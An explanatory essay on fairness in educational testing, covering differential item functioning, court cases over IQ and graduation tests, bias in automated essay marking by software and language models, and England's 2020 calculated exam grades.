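Suppose recent arrivals get question 7 on Ruth's exam right less often than pupils who grew up reading English. The question may be biased, but the arrivals may also have learned less mathematics. To check for bias, test-makers need to compare pupils from the two groups who are equally good at mathematics. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace this idea to a 1979 definition, under which a question is unbiased if people with the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. If those probabilities differ, the question shows *differential item functioning*,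 or DIF.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so analysts take pupils with similar total scores and compare how often the two groups answer a particular question correctly. Here are made-up results for question 7 from 200 pupils.

| Total score | Group | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–59 | Fluent readers | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 40–59 | Recent arrivals | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 60–79 | Fluent readers | 60 | 20 | 75% |
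| 60–79 | Recent arrivals | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The *odds* of a right answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the lower band, the odds are 30/20 = 1.5 for fluent readers and 20/30 = 0.67 for recent arrivals, so the odds ratio is 2.25. In the upper band it is 3. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one ratio. For each band, multiply the fluent readers who were right by the arrivals who were wrong, and divide by the number of pupils in the band. Add up the results. Then do the same with the fluent readers who were wrong and the arrivals who were right, and divide the first total by the second:

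(30 × 30/100 + 60 × 10/100) ÷ (20 × 20/100 + 20 × 10/100) = (9 + 6) ÷ (4 + 2) = 2.5

Among pupils with similar totals, the odds of getting question 7 right are two and a half times as high for fluent readers as for the arrivals. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test-maker, treats a difference as large if the ratio is above about 1.9 or below about 0.53, provided there are enough pupils to rule out chance. Real analyses use much narrower score bands, because in a band as wide as 40 to 59, the fluent readers might still be better at mathematics on average than the arrivals.

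The tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias in a question. Perhaps question 7 asks how much a commuter saves with a season ticket, and the arrivals don't know what a season ticket is. That has nothing to do with mathematics, and the school should reword the question. But perhaps the phrase that confuses them is "at least 12 but fewer than 20". Understanding that phrase is arguably part of mathematics, in which case their wrong answers reflect a real gap in what they can do. The ratio could be 2.5 in both cases, so somebody has to decide what the exam should measure, and Price and Lowe might well decide differently. Nancy Cole, who had proposed a statistical definition of fair selection in 1973, concluded in 2001 that researchers had found no statistic that "could unambiguously indicate whether or not an item is fair" (quoted in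 Hutchinson and Mitchell).

### When the whole test is biased

DIF analysis can also miss a disadvantage that affects all questions about equally, which matters a good deal for Ruth. Suppose every recent arrival loses ten marks to slow reading, spread evenly over the paper. Ruth scored 58 but would have scored 68 if she read fluently. The analysis matches her with fluent readers who also scored 58 and who are weaker at mathematics than she is. On each question, her better mathematics roughly offsets her slower reading, so she does about as well as they do. Every odds ratio is therefore close to 1, and the analysis flags none of the questions.

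Analysts can partly correct for this by removing the flagged questions from the total score and matching pupils again on the remaining questions. This works if only a few questions are biased, but if every question on the test is equally biased, there are no unbiased questions to match on.

Finding this kind of bias takes evidence from outside the test. Ruth's 74 on Lowe's untimed paper is a small piece of such evidence, though Lowe would also need to know how much fluent readers improve without a time limit. Another check, which Anne Cleary introduced in the 1960s, is whether the same score predicts the same later results in each group.

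### The Golden Rule settlement

This leaves test-makers with a lot of discretion, and people who distrust them may want a firm rule. In the 1970s the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued ETS and the Illinois insurance regulator, claiming that the state's licensing exam for insurance agents discriminated against Black applicants. In a 1984 settlement, ETS agreed to prefer questions that at least 40 per cent of Black and of white candidates answered correctly, and on which the two groups' success rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. Within each subject area, it would use up these questions before any others, starting with those that had the smallest gaps.

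The rule is appealing because if two questions cover the same content equally well, it seems perverse to choose the one that more Black candidates get wrong. It is also appealing because anyone can check whether the test-maker has followed it.

But the rule compares the groups without matching them, so it can't distinguish a biased question from one that reveals a real difference in knowledge. Suppose that, among the 200 pupils, 40 per cent of the lower band and 90 per cent of the upper band get question 8 right, whatever their first language, so its odds ratio is 1. Yet 71 per cent of all fluent readers get it right, against 54 per cent of recent arrivals, because more of the fluent readers are in the upper band. The gap is over 15 points, so question 8 is among the last to be chosen under the rule. Question 9, which 60 per cent of the lower band and 70 per cent of the upper band get right,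 has a gap of only 3 points, so it is chosen before question 8. But question 9 is much worse at telling strong pupils from weak ones. A test-maker who follows the rule for every question may end up with an exam that shows smaller gaps mainly because it measures pupils' knowledge less well.

Test specialists made this objection forcefully. *Golden Rule Revisited* (Faggen, 1987) introduced a set of articles on the settlement in the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice*. ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, publicly called the settlement a mistake. The rule can also fail in the other direction, by letting a biased question pass. If the group that the question disadvantages is stronger overall, the two groups' success rates may be nearly equal.

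### Extra time

Whether Ruth should get extra time also depends on the construct. The Standards call adjustments that "do not alter the assessed construct" *accommodations*. A braille mathematics paper for a blind pupil is an example. Adjustments that do alter it are *modifications*, and scores obtained with them don't mean the same as scores obtained without them.

The same adjustment can remove an irrelevant obstacle from one test and change what another measures. Reading the questions aloud leaves a mathematics exam largely intact, but on a reading test it may replace the skill being tested. England's multiplication tables check gives eight- and nine-year-olds six seconds per question because it tests quick recall, and a minute per question would stop it from testing that. If the school wants to know whether Ruth can solve problems, and limits the time only because somebody else needs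 the hall at noon, extra time removes an irrelevant obstacle. But if Price is right that speed belongs in a mathematics mark, extra time changes what the mark means.

Researchers have tried to settle such questions by experiment. Rodriguez and Thurlow trace the reasoning to S. E. Phillips, who asked in 1994 whether people without disabilities would also benefit from an accommodation. If they would, it might be hard to defend giving it only to some. In 2000 Lynn Fuchs and colleagues proposed the *differential boost* hypothesis, that a good accommodation raises the scores of pupils with disabilities without changing other pupils' scores. In 2005 Stephen Sireci and colleagues replaced it with a weaker *interaction* hypothesis, that everyone may gain but pupils with disabilities should gain more.

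To test these hypotheses, researchers give both groups a test with and without the accommodation. Suppose extra time raises the average score of pupils with disabilities from 50 to 60 and that of other pupils from 70 to 73. The interaction hypothesis fails and the differential boost hypothesis holds. Sireci and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they reviewed experiments on extra time. Both groups gained, but pupils with disabilities gained more. Later reviews, which Rodriguez and Thurlow summarise, agree that accommodations generally make a difference, but the effects vary in complicated ways with the subject, the kind of accommodation and how the school provides it.

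The smaller gain still matters. A pupil without a disability who got 58, and would have got 61 with extra time, misses the advanced class by two marks and could fairly complain. One answer is for the school to give everyone more time if nearly everyone does better with it and speed isn't part of the construct. This follows the spirit of *universal design*, which means planning a test from the start so that fewer people need special arrangements, for example by allowing enough time and avoiding needlessly difficult language.

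Schools also can't use averages to identify which pupils need help. Rodriguez and Thurlow report that the share of American students with disabilities who are due accommodations in state tests ranges from 0.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the state, grade and subject. Need seems unlikely to vary that much, although the figures don't separate students by type of disability. Similar pupils in different states may well get different amounts of time.

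### Two judges and the IQ tests

American courts have had to judge tests with less evidence than any of these methods require. California used IQ scores in placing children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", the official term then. Black children were 10 per cent of the state's pupils and about 25 per cent of those in the classes. On one widely used test, Black children averaged 88 and white children 103. At the cutoff the state had used, about 2 per cent of all children would score low enough to qualify for the classes, compared with about 15 per cent of Black children.

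In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), federal district judge Robert Peckham ruled that the IQ tests California used to place children in special education classes were racially and culturally biased, and that the state had not validated them for this use. The tests' developers had set the scoring norms on white children alone, and when they later added Black children to the sample, they hardly changed the questions. In one large study, the gap between Black and white children's scores was about 12 points in vocabulary but only 2 in a number-coding task. Peckham also cited a question about what to do if a smaller child hits you. The "correct" answer was not to hit back, and Black six- and seven-year-olds missed it more than twice as often as white children did.

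Not all of this evidence is equally good. The figure for the fighting question comes from unmatched groups, so it has the same flaw as the Golden Rule comparison. Peckham also held that an unbiased test of ability should yield the same pattern of scores in different groups, and noted that test-makers had revised an earlier IQ test because boys and girls scored differently. That standard is too strong as a general account of measurement bias, because groups with unequal schooling may really differ in what they can do. His argument about validation is much stronger. The state was using the scores to put children more or less permanently into what he called "educationally dead-end" classes. To justify that, it needed to show that a low score meant a child couldn't learn ordinary school subjects, and it hadn't. An appeals court later upheld his ruling under federal statutes but reversed his constitutional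 findings.

A year after Peckham's decision, a federal judge in Chicago reached the opposite conclusion about much the same tests. Black children there were 62 per cent of pupils and 82 per cent of those in special classes, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Parents in Action on Special Education (PASE) v. Hannon*. In *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980), Judge John Grady found the experts on both sides unpersuasive, so he judged each question himself. He thought eight questions on the Wechsler tests and one on the Stanford-Binet were biased or suspect, including the one about fighting and one that asked the colour of rubies. He decided these were too few to put many children in the wrong class, especially as teachers and psychologists also considered other information before placing a child.

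A judge using Grady's method can spot a suspect question, such as one about rubies, but can't see how children actually answered it. A question that looks harmless may be much harder for one group than for another. A DIF analysis would have helped both Grady and Peckham, but a witness from one test publisher told Peckham's court that the companies had never systematically compared Black and white children's answers to each question.

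The judges might have disagreed even with perfect data, because they were asking different things. Grady asked whether the test questions were biased, while Peckham asked the state to justify using the scores in a way that produced such lopsided results. Rodriguez and Thurlow lean towards Peckham's approach. They imagine a reading test that picks out 80 to 90 per cent of students of colour for remedial teaching but only 10 per cent of white students, and say a school should not use it, however good it is technically. Their conclusion seems too quick if the remedial teaching is good and the pupils need it, but it is much more convincing if the class teaches them very little.

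California's remedy created new problems. In 1986 Peckham extended his order, banning IQ tests for Black children referred to any special education class. Some Black parents who wanted the tests challenged the extension, and he withdrew it in 1992. An appeals court upheld his decision in September 1994, but the state education department announced the next day that its ban would remain (Education Week, 1994). In the Los Angeles Times' *Mother Dismayed as Race, IQ Test Collide*, a mother describes learning that because her daughter Brianna was African American, she could not take a test that might have helped identify her learning problem. "They need to have appropriate tests for everybody", the mother said.

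### Testing what schools have taught

A test can be free of all these faults and still cover material that a pupil never had the chance to learn. In 1978 Florida passed a law requiring high-school students to pass a basic-skills test to get a diploma. Ten Black students from Hillsborough County sued, in *Debra P. v. Turlington*. After three attempts, about 20 per cent of Black students in the final year had not passed, compared with about 2 per cent of white students. Many of the Black students had started school when Florida's schools were still segregated.

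The trial judge, George Carr, upheld the test in 1979 but made the state wait until the 1982–83 school year before denying anyone a diploma (Florida Department of Education, *Summary of Debra P. v. Turlington*). By then, students would have spent all their school years in desegregated schools. In 1981 an appeals court added that a state may require such a test only if it is "a fair test of that which was taught" (quoted in Cloaking Inequity, *Courts on high-stakes tests*). Florida also had to show that past segregation had not caused the racial gap in results. Carr decided in 1983 that the state had shown both, and another appeals court agreed the following year (Walton, 1984).

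This complaint differs from measurement bias because the score may be accurate. If a student can't add fractions because nobody taught her to, a test that shows she can't is working properly. DIF analysis would find nothing wrong with it, and a teacher could use the result to plan lessons. But it is unfair for the state to use the result to deny her a diploma before teaching her the material, and rewriting the questions wouldn't fix that.

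*Debra P.* gives students only limited protection, however. Florida proved its case partly with surveys that asked teachers and students across the state what their schools had covered. A student whose own teacher was ill for half the year and never got to fractions could still fail the test and lose her diploma, even though the courts had found that Florida taught what it tested.

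## Marking by machine

Adding two fractions has one right answer, so anyone can mark it. Essays are harder to mark, because two careful teachers can give the same essay different marks, and reading a hundred of them takes days. Software that marks essays would save time, and it seems likely to treat every pupil the same.

### Two ways to produce a mark

The older kind of software learns from essays that people have already marked. Its designers choose features that a computer can count, and the software works out how much weight each feature needs to bring its marks as close as possible to the human ones. Suppose it arrives at this invented formula:

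mark = 40 + 0.04 × number of words − 0.5 × number of spelling mistakes

Ruth writes a history essay that makes a good argument in 400 plain words, with 12 spelling mistakes. She gets 40 + 16 − 6 = 50. A classmate makes a weaker argument in 700 words, with 4 mistakes, and gets 40 + 28 − 2 = 66. Real systems may use more than a thousand features, but their designers face the same choice about length. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explains that a feature unrelated to quality can still bring the marks closer to human ones. Length can do this if the pupils who wrote more also tended to get higher marks, even if nobody believes that long essays are better.

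The newer method uses a general language model such as ChatGPT. Someone gives the model the essay and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark, and the model generates a mark. It needs no training on the particular exam, which is a big attraction in England, where exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. But unlike with the formula above, nobody can trace how the model got from essay to mark. The model can generate an explanation, but this may not match the process that produced the mark.

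Both methods depend on somebody's standard. If the people who marked the training essays were harsh on some pupils, the older software will mark those pupils harshly too. A language model given only a rubric hasn't learned from those markers, but the vast body of text it was trained on may contain other biases. People also write the rubric, and if it rewards "fluent expression", Ruth may lose marks in history for her English.

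Unusual answers are a problem for both human markers and software. If a pupil answers a history question as a dialogue between two kings, the software may have been trained on few such essays, while a human marker can at least follow the kings' argument. Software can also give strange answers too much credit. Williamson cites research on marking systems built on BERT, an early language model from Google, which gave undeserved marks to shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language. Since most English exam answers are handwritten, software must also transcribe them before marking, and it may replace a rare word with a common one or correct a pupil's mistake.

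### How closely machines match people

Automated marking has a long history in the GRE, a test for admission to graduate schools, and the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Baker and Hawn's *Algorithmic Bias in Education* lists studies by Brent Bridgeman and colleagues from 2009 and 2012 among the early warnings that such software may work less well for some groups. The 2012 study compared human marks with those from e-rater, ETS's feature-based system. The marks were very similar for most groups, but test-takers from mainland China tended to get higher marks from e-rater than from people. A gap like this does not show whether the software or the human markers are right about a group.

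Recent studies have mostly tested language models on university essays. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays from three British universities, then compared the models' combined marks with the official ones.

| University | Essays | Same degree class as human mark | Average difference in marks | Agreement corrected for chance (1 = perfect) |
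|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect the range of grades explains the differences. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where all the essays came from supervised exams, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were all coursework. If most essays deserve the same class, a model that gives every essay that class will often be right. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Cambridge also comes first on the measure that corrects for chance. Whatever the cause, a university can't assume that results from elsewhere will hold for its own students.

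The models also rewarded style more than people did. They gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more linking words, but these features hardly predicted the human marks. Ruth's short, plain essay would probably get a lower mark as a result.

In a smaller study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, using four ways of prompting each model. Times Higher Education reported on the study in August 2026 in *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). The human average was 66.1. Seven of the eight combinations of model and prompting method gave a higher average, although one of those differences was small enough to be chance. The prompting method made a large difference.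 With only the rubric and the essay, GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 3.6 marks below the human markers, but when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat, it averaged 7.3 above them.

The language models' marks barely distinguish weak essays from strong ones, which is a bigger problem than the difference in averages. Kay and colleagues' statistical model predicts that an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the language models, and one with 80 would get about 67, so the weakest students gain and the best lose. If every student gained seven marks instead, their order would stay the same and the university could simply subtract seven.

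A second human marker might also produce some of this narrowing. Only one person marked each essay, and some of those who gave an 80 were probably being generous, so a colleague would tend to give a bit less. The study had no second set of human marks with which to measure the difference. But OpRaise found a milder version of the pattern using marks that universities had already moderated. Essays with a human mark of 75 got several marks less from every model, and essays with 50 got several more. These figures date quickly because companies replace their models every few months.

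### Changing only the pupil

Comparing machine marks with human ones can't isolate the effect of a pupil's background, because different pupils write different essays. An experiment can keep the essay the same. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes one by a researcher named Warr. She had ChatGPT 3.5 score identical pieces of writing alongside descriptions of an imaginary eighth-grader, varying the pupil's race, family income and type of school. The model tended to give lower scores when the description mentioned a low income or an underperforming public school. This is good evidence of bias, because nothing in the writing could justify the difference. But the model is now very old, and a teacher could avoid this particular problem by telling the software nothing about the pupil.

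That may not be enough, because the writing itself contains clues. In a 2024 study that Williamson describes, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang asked GPT-4o to score essays and to predict the writers' race or ethnicity. GPT-4o was better at predicting ethnicity than at predicting scores. The gap between its scores and the human scores also differed between the predicted groups, and the researchers couldn't tell which aspects of the essays were responsible. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that scoring errors for non-native writers of English were larger when the model correctly identified them as non-native. The model's guess may affect its marking, or the essays with the most obviously foreign English may be the hardest to mark.

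*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the writing style in mathematics, programming and essay tasks and gives no description of the pupil. A lower mark for informal English would be measurement bias in mathematics, but in an English essay, style may be part of what the teacher wants to assess.

Models that help pupils rather than mark their work raise a similar question. The same paper describes a study which found that nine language models adjusted the difficulty and framing of explanations for students from different backgrounds. An easier explanation might be what a struggling pupil needs, or it might reflect a low expectation based only on her parents' income. Neither she nor her teacher is likely to notice the adjustment, because she sees only her own version.

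### Does equal agreement make the marking fair?

An exam board's software may agree with human markers equally well for boys and girls, rich and poor students, and recent arrivals and everyone else, but it could still mark unfairly.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the human marks are biased. Imagine that Ruth and a fluent classmate write history essays that both deserve 65, but human markers give the classmate 65 and Ruth 60 because they dislike her awkward English. Software that copies these marks agrees with the human markers on both pupils, but Ruth still loses five marks. It would be fairer for the software to give both pupils 65, but it would then fail the board's check because it would disagree with the human markers about recent arrivals.

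The human marks could also be fair while the software rewards the wrong thing. Williamson quotes researchers who warn that people and machines can produce closely matching marks "even when humans and machines focus on different features". For example, length may go with quality equally well in every group, in which case software that mostly counts words will pass the check. It will still undermark pupils who write good short essays, and the board won't notice because it never thought of those pupils as a group. Once pupils learn that longer essays get higher marks, those with tutors may be the first to start padding. Under professional guidance, agreement between human and machine marks is therefore not enough. A board might also check whether the marks fit other evidence of the same skill, and which changes to an essay raise its mark.

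Another objection would apply even if AI marked perfectly. Some students in OpRaise's focus groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, and both students and staff thought universities owe it to students to have a person read their work. Ofqual does not allow exam boards to use AI as the sole marker, partly because its rules require human judgement.

It is not obvious how far this objection reaches. Hardly anyone minds when a machine marks a multiple-choice test. An essay is different because the pupil is trying to convince somebody, and it seems odd to ask her to do that if nobody is going to read it. But an examiner who marks hundreds of anonymous scripts can't offer much of a relationship either, and pupils' expectations might change if schools told them in advance. The objection seems strongest for classwork, where a teacher who reads Ruth's essay learns what to teach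 her next. (Whether she is also owed reasons and an appeal is a more general question.)

### Inconsistent people and consistent machines

Defenders of automated marking can reply that human marking isn't a very high standard. OpRaise notes that even two human markers often agree only moderately about essays, so a pupil's mark depends partly on who reads her work. When the researchers had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, GPT-5.4 gave identical marks 84 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 99 per cent. Software is also easier to test for bias, because a school can submit the same essay a thousand times under different names, whereas a teacher would soon recognise it. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue more generally that people hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than they hold each other.

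This is a good reply to anyone who compares software with an ideal marker. But consistency can make an error worse. Suppose ten different people mark Ruth's ten exam papers, and each is a few marks too harsh or too generous at random. Most of their errors will cancel out. If one program takes four marks off every paper because she writes briefly, she loses 40 marks, and so does every other pupil who writes as she does. Paul Newton, whose work Williamson discusses, observes that the public tolerates random error in marking better than bias. Human markers can share a bias too. If most of them dislike awkward English, their errors won't cancel out either, and the software may be fairer to Ruth.

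The political philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects to comparing a machine with a single person's mind, because institutions add procedures to correct for individual weaknesses. Exam boards train their markers, check them against senior examiners and monitor their marks. Software could be part of such a process by marking every paper alongside a person, with a second person reading any paper on which the two marks differ widely. This uses the software's consistency without letting it decide anyone's mark, and it seems much easier to defend than replacing the markers. The board would still need to check whether the process works equally well for all groups, and keep checking, because companies sometimes change their models without telling anyone.

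### Rating soft skills

People roughly agree on what makes a good essay, but they agree much less on what makes someone good at "soft" skills such as communication and collaboration. According to The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026), in July 2026 the company Legend.org bought the Mastery Transcript Consortium, a group of 400 American schools with report cards that track such skills. The company is developing AI tools to help teachers rate them. Its co-founder Matt Sornson said that software could assess communication from videos of presentations, using tone of voice, posture and eye contact.

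But it is far from clear that eye contact is part of communicating well. Some autistic pupils find it difficult, and some families teach children that staring at an adult is rude. Such a pupil could explain photosynthesis so that the whole class understands it and still get a low rating from the software. Comparing the software with teachers wouldn't settle whether the rating is fair, because teachers may disagree about eye contact, and educators and researchers are still developing the indicators the tools will use.

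Sornson stresses that AI only does a first pass and that the teacher always chooses the final grade. That is a safeguard if teachers form their own opinion before they see the AI's rating. Otherwise, they may just adjust the rating slightly, and eye contact will become part of the grade without anyone having decided that it should.

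## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled England's summer exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to produce grades for pupils who had not sat exams. The formula did not use AI, although politicians came to call it "the algorithm". The case is a useful test of whether a statistical standard of fairness can be enough, because the grades kept the gaps between social groups close to those of earlier years, but the public rejected them within four days.

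The dispute was mainly about A levels, which universities use to choose students. Pupils usually take them at 18, often in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. Most pupils have already taken another set of exams, GCSEs, at 16.

### How the formula worked

For each subject, schools sent in the grade each pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and the pupil's place in a rank order. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why Ofqual didn't just award the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day, but every year some pupils have a bad day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so two equally good pupils could get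 different grades. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual kept the rankings and, in most classes, replaced the grades.

For each subject in each school, the formula predicted the share of pupils who would get a particular grade or better:

P = (1 − r) × c + r × (c + q − p)

This simplifies to P = c + r × (q − p). Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in recent years. The term *p* is the share Ofqual would have expected among those past pupils, given their GCSE results and how pupils with similar results did nationally, and *q* is the same figure for this year's pupils. If this year's pupils did better in their GCSEs, *q* is larger than *p* and the prediction goes up. The term *r* is the share of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could find, for this year's pupils or the past ones, whichever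 is lower. If it could find none, *r* is 0 and the prediction is just the school's past record.

A hypothetical school has 20 pupils in its chemistry class this year. It entered 60 pupils over the previous three years, and none got above a B. Ofqual can find earlier results for 18 of the 20, so *r* is 0.9.

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Expected of past pupils (p) | Expected of this year's pupils (q) | Prediction (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
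|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| A | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1.8% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 22% | 27% | 24.5% | 5 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 55% | 54.5% | 11 |
| D | 80% | 79% | 83% | 83.6% | 17 |
| E | 95% | 94% | 96% | 96.8% | 19 |

The exam boards then give out these grades in the order of the school's ranking. The top five pupils get Bs, the next six get Cs, and so on down to the pupil ranked twentieth, who gets a U for an exam that never took place. (A final national adjustment could still move pupils who were close to a boundary.)

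Nadia is ranked first, and her teachers are confident that she would have got an A*, but she gets a B. The predicted share of pupils getting an A or better is 1.8 per cent, which in her class is about a third of a pupil and rounds to zero. In a class this big, the teachers' grades don't affect the result, so she would have got the same B if they had put her down for a C, as long as they still ranked her first.

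Better GCSE results would have helped Nadia only by improving the grades available to her class. Suppose her results put her in the third-highest tenth of pupils nationally. On the example figures in Ofqual's report, if they had put her in the top tenth instead, the class's expected number of grades at A or better would have risen by about 0.6, and its expected number of A*s by about 0.3. That would have been enough for one A but no A*. The A would have gone to the pupil the teachers ranked first, whether or not that was Nadia.

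### The exception for small classes

The formula is not much use for three pupils, because past results in a tiny class say little about the next one. Ofqual measured size with a kind of average, the harmonic mean, of this year's entry and the number of past pupils in the data:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5/this year's entry + 0.5/past entry)

Ofqual used the teachers' grades when a class's calculated size was below 5 and only the formula when it was above 15. Between those sizes, it combined the two on a sliding scale. For example, a Latin class of 8 with 24 past pupils has a calculated size of 12, so the teachers' grades get 30 per cent of the weight and the formula gets 70 per cent.

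Teachers' grades were generally optimistic, so this exception helped pupils in small classes. Ofqual expected this and could have kept national results level by marking down larger classes, but it decided that this would be unfair to the pupils in them and let overall results rise a little. Pupils in larger classes still had to compete for university places with those who had benefited from the exception.

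### What happened on results day

Pupils got their A-level results on 13 August. Of the 718,276 grades, 39.1 per cent were lower than the teachers' grades, 58.7 per cent were the same and 2.2 per cent were higher. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4 per cent were within one grade of the teachers' grades. But one grade can decide a university place, and most pupils take several subjects, so they could lose a grade in more than one. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues found in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that 10.3 per cent of pupils had lost three or more grades in total.

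Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that the share of grades at A or A* rose more at private schools than at any other type of school or college, except a small mixed group that includes tutorial colleges and language schools. The last column gives pupils' final grades, after the government and Ofqual changed their policy.

| Share of grades at A or A* | 2019 exams | Formula, 2020 | Final, 2020 |
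|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Comprehensive schools | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

Ofqual attributed the differences between types of school mainly to small classes. About 8 per cent of private-school entries were in classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 0.6 per cent at sixth-form colleges. In these small private-school classes, 59.7 per cent of grades were A or A*.

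This can't be the whole explanation, because without those classes the private-school figure is still about 47.7 per cent, well above the 43.3 per cent of 2019. The sliding scale probably accounts for some of the remainder, since it gave teachers' grades some weight in middle-sized classes too. The formula doesn't mention private schools, but a rule about class size, adopted for a sound statistical reason, favoured them because of how they organise their teaching.

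### Did the formula make the gaps worse?

Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) reported what looked like a clear answer. When the formula replaced the teachers' grades, the share of grades at C or above fell by 10.42 percentage points for the poorest pupils and by 8.34 for the best-off. But Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), where these figures come from, also shows the opposite pattern at the top. (CAGs, or centre assessment grades, are the teachers' grades.) It sorts pupils into thirds by how deprived their home area is. Subtracting the share for the most deprived third from the share for the least deprived third gives these gaps, in percentage points:

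| Grade or better | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Formula, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| A | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| B | 10.2 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| C | 7.6 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

The formula narrowed the gap between poorer pupils and others at A and A* compared with the teachers' grades, but widened it at B and C. Compared with the 2019 exams, it narrowed the gap at every grade in the table. Accurate figures can therefore support calling the formula either good or bad for poorer pupils, depending on the grade and baseline chosen.

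The teachers' generous grades narrowed the gap at C or above partly because better-off pupils had less room to gain. About 80 per cent of their grades were already C or above in 2019.

Noden and colleagues found no link between social background and losing three or more grades after accounting for pupils' schools and subjects. This is good evidence that the formula didn't disadvantage poorer pupils relative to others at the same school. But it doesn't answer the complaint about Nadia's chemistry class, because her school's record held down her grade and the analysis holds the school constant.

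### "Someone else's D"

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, defended the formula to Parliament's Education Committee on 2 September 2020. He said that standardising had improved fairness because pupils' grades depended less on how optimistic their school was, and because private schools had a smaller advantage than teachers' grades would have given them (transcript, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020).

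The figures for top grades support him on the second point. The gap between private and comprehensive schools at A or above was 26.6 points under the formula and 27.7 in the final grades, which were nearly all the teachers' own. But the gap had been 23.8 in 2019, so an MP could also accurately complain that private schools had pulled further ahead.

Some pupils had a different objection, according to Christian Wakeford, an MP on the committee. They described their result as "someone else's D", meaning a grade that earlier pupils at their school had earned. This was only partly right, because a pupil's place in the ranking depended on her own work, but the school's record largely determined which grade that place received. Nadia could do nothing about that record. If she had been first in a class with the same GCSE results at a school with a stronger record, she might well have got her A*.

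Taylor rightly said that "there are two different ideas of fairness here". His claim is about how schools, social groups and years compare, while the pupils' claim is about what each of them is owed, whatever anyone else gets. Both claims can be true of the same set of grades. If two girls from similar homes at the same school would have got an A and a B in the exam, and the formula swaps their grades, the school's results are still as they should be, and so are the figures for girls, poorer pupils and the country. But one girl has a lower grade than she would have earned, and comparing groups could not reveal this.

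Taylor gave the example of 1,000 pupils who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them will underperform in the exam and get a B, so a system that aims for normal results has to give about 200 of them a B. Yet each of the 1,000 can reasonably think of herself as an A student. Pupils who miss the A in a normal year have at least had the chance to earn it, but in 2020 about 200 would get a B without that chance.

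Ofqual could reply that exams are inaccurate too. In Ofqual's test on 2019 data, the formula was roughly as accurate as ordinary marking. But the test assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly, which nobody could check for 2020. And even if both methods make equally many mistakes, an examiner who gets Nadia's grade wrong has misjudged something she wrote, and she can ask for it to be marked again. Taylor conceded that pupils had lacked "the appropriate degree of agency".

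Ofqual knew that some pupils, like Nadia, might get anomalous results. Its officials estimated that this might affect about 0.2 per cent of results and considered extra rules to correct them in advance, but their lawyers advised that such rules would be arbitrary. Pupils could still appeal, but their school had to bring the appeal unless they alleged bias or discrimination. They could also sit exams in the autumn. Taylor said Ofqual first saw this as a fair offer because universities might hold places open until January, but by July it was clear that universities had made no arrangements to do so.

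### Back to the teachers' grades

On 17 August, Ofqual announced that each pupil would get the higher of the formula's grade and the teachers' grade, so Nadia got her A*. For nearly 98 per cent of A-level entries, the final grade was the teachers' grade.

The change made grades harder to compare between years. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found that the teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than grades in previous years. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, so an employer could not treat an A from 2020 as equal to one from the year before.

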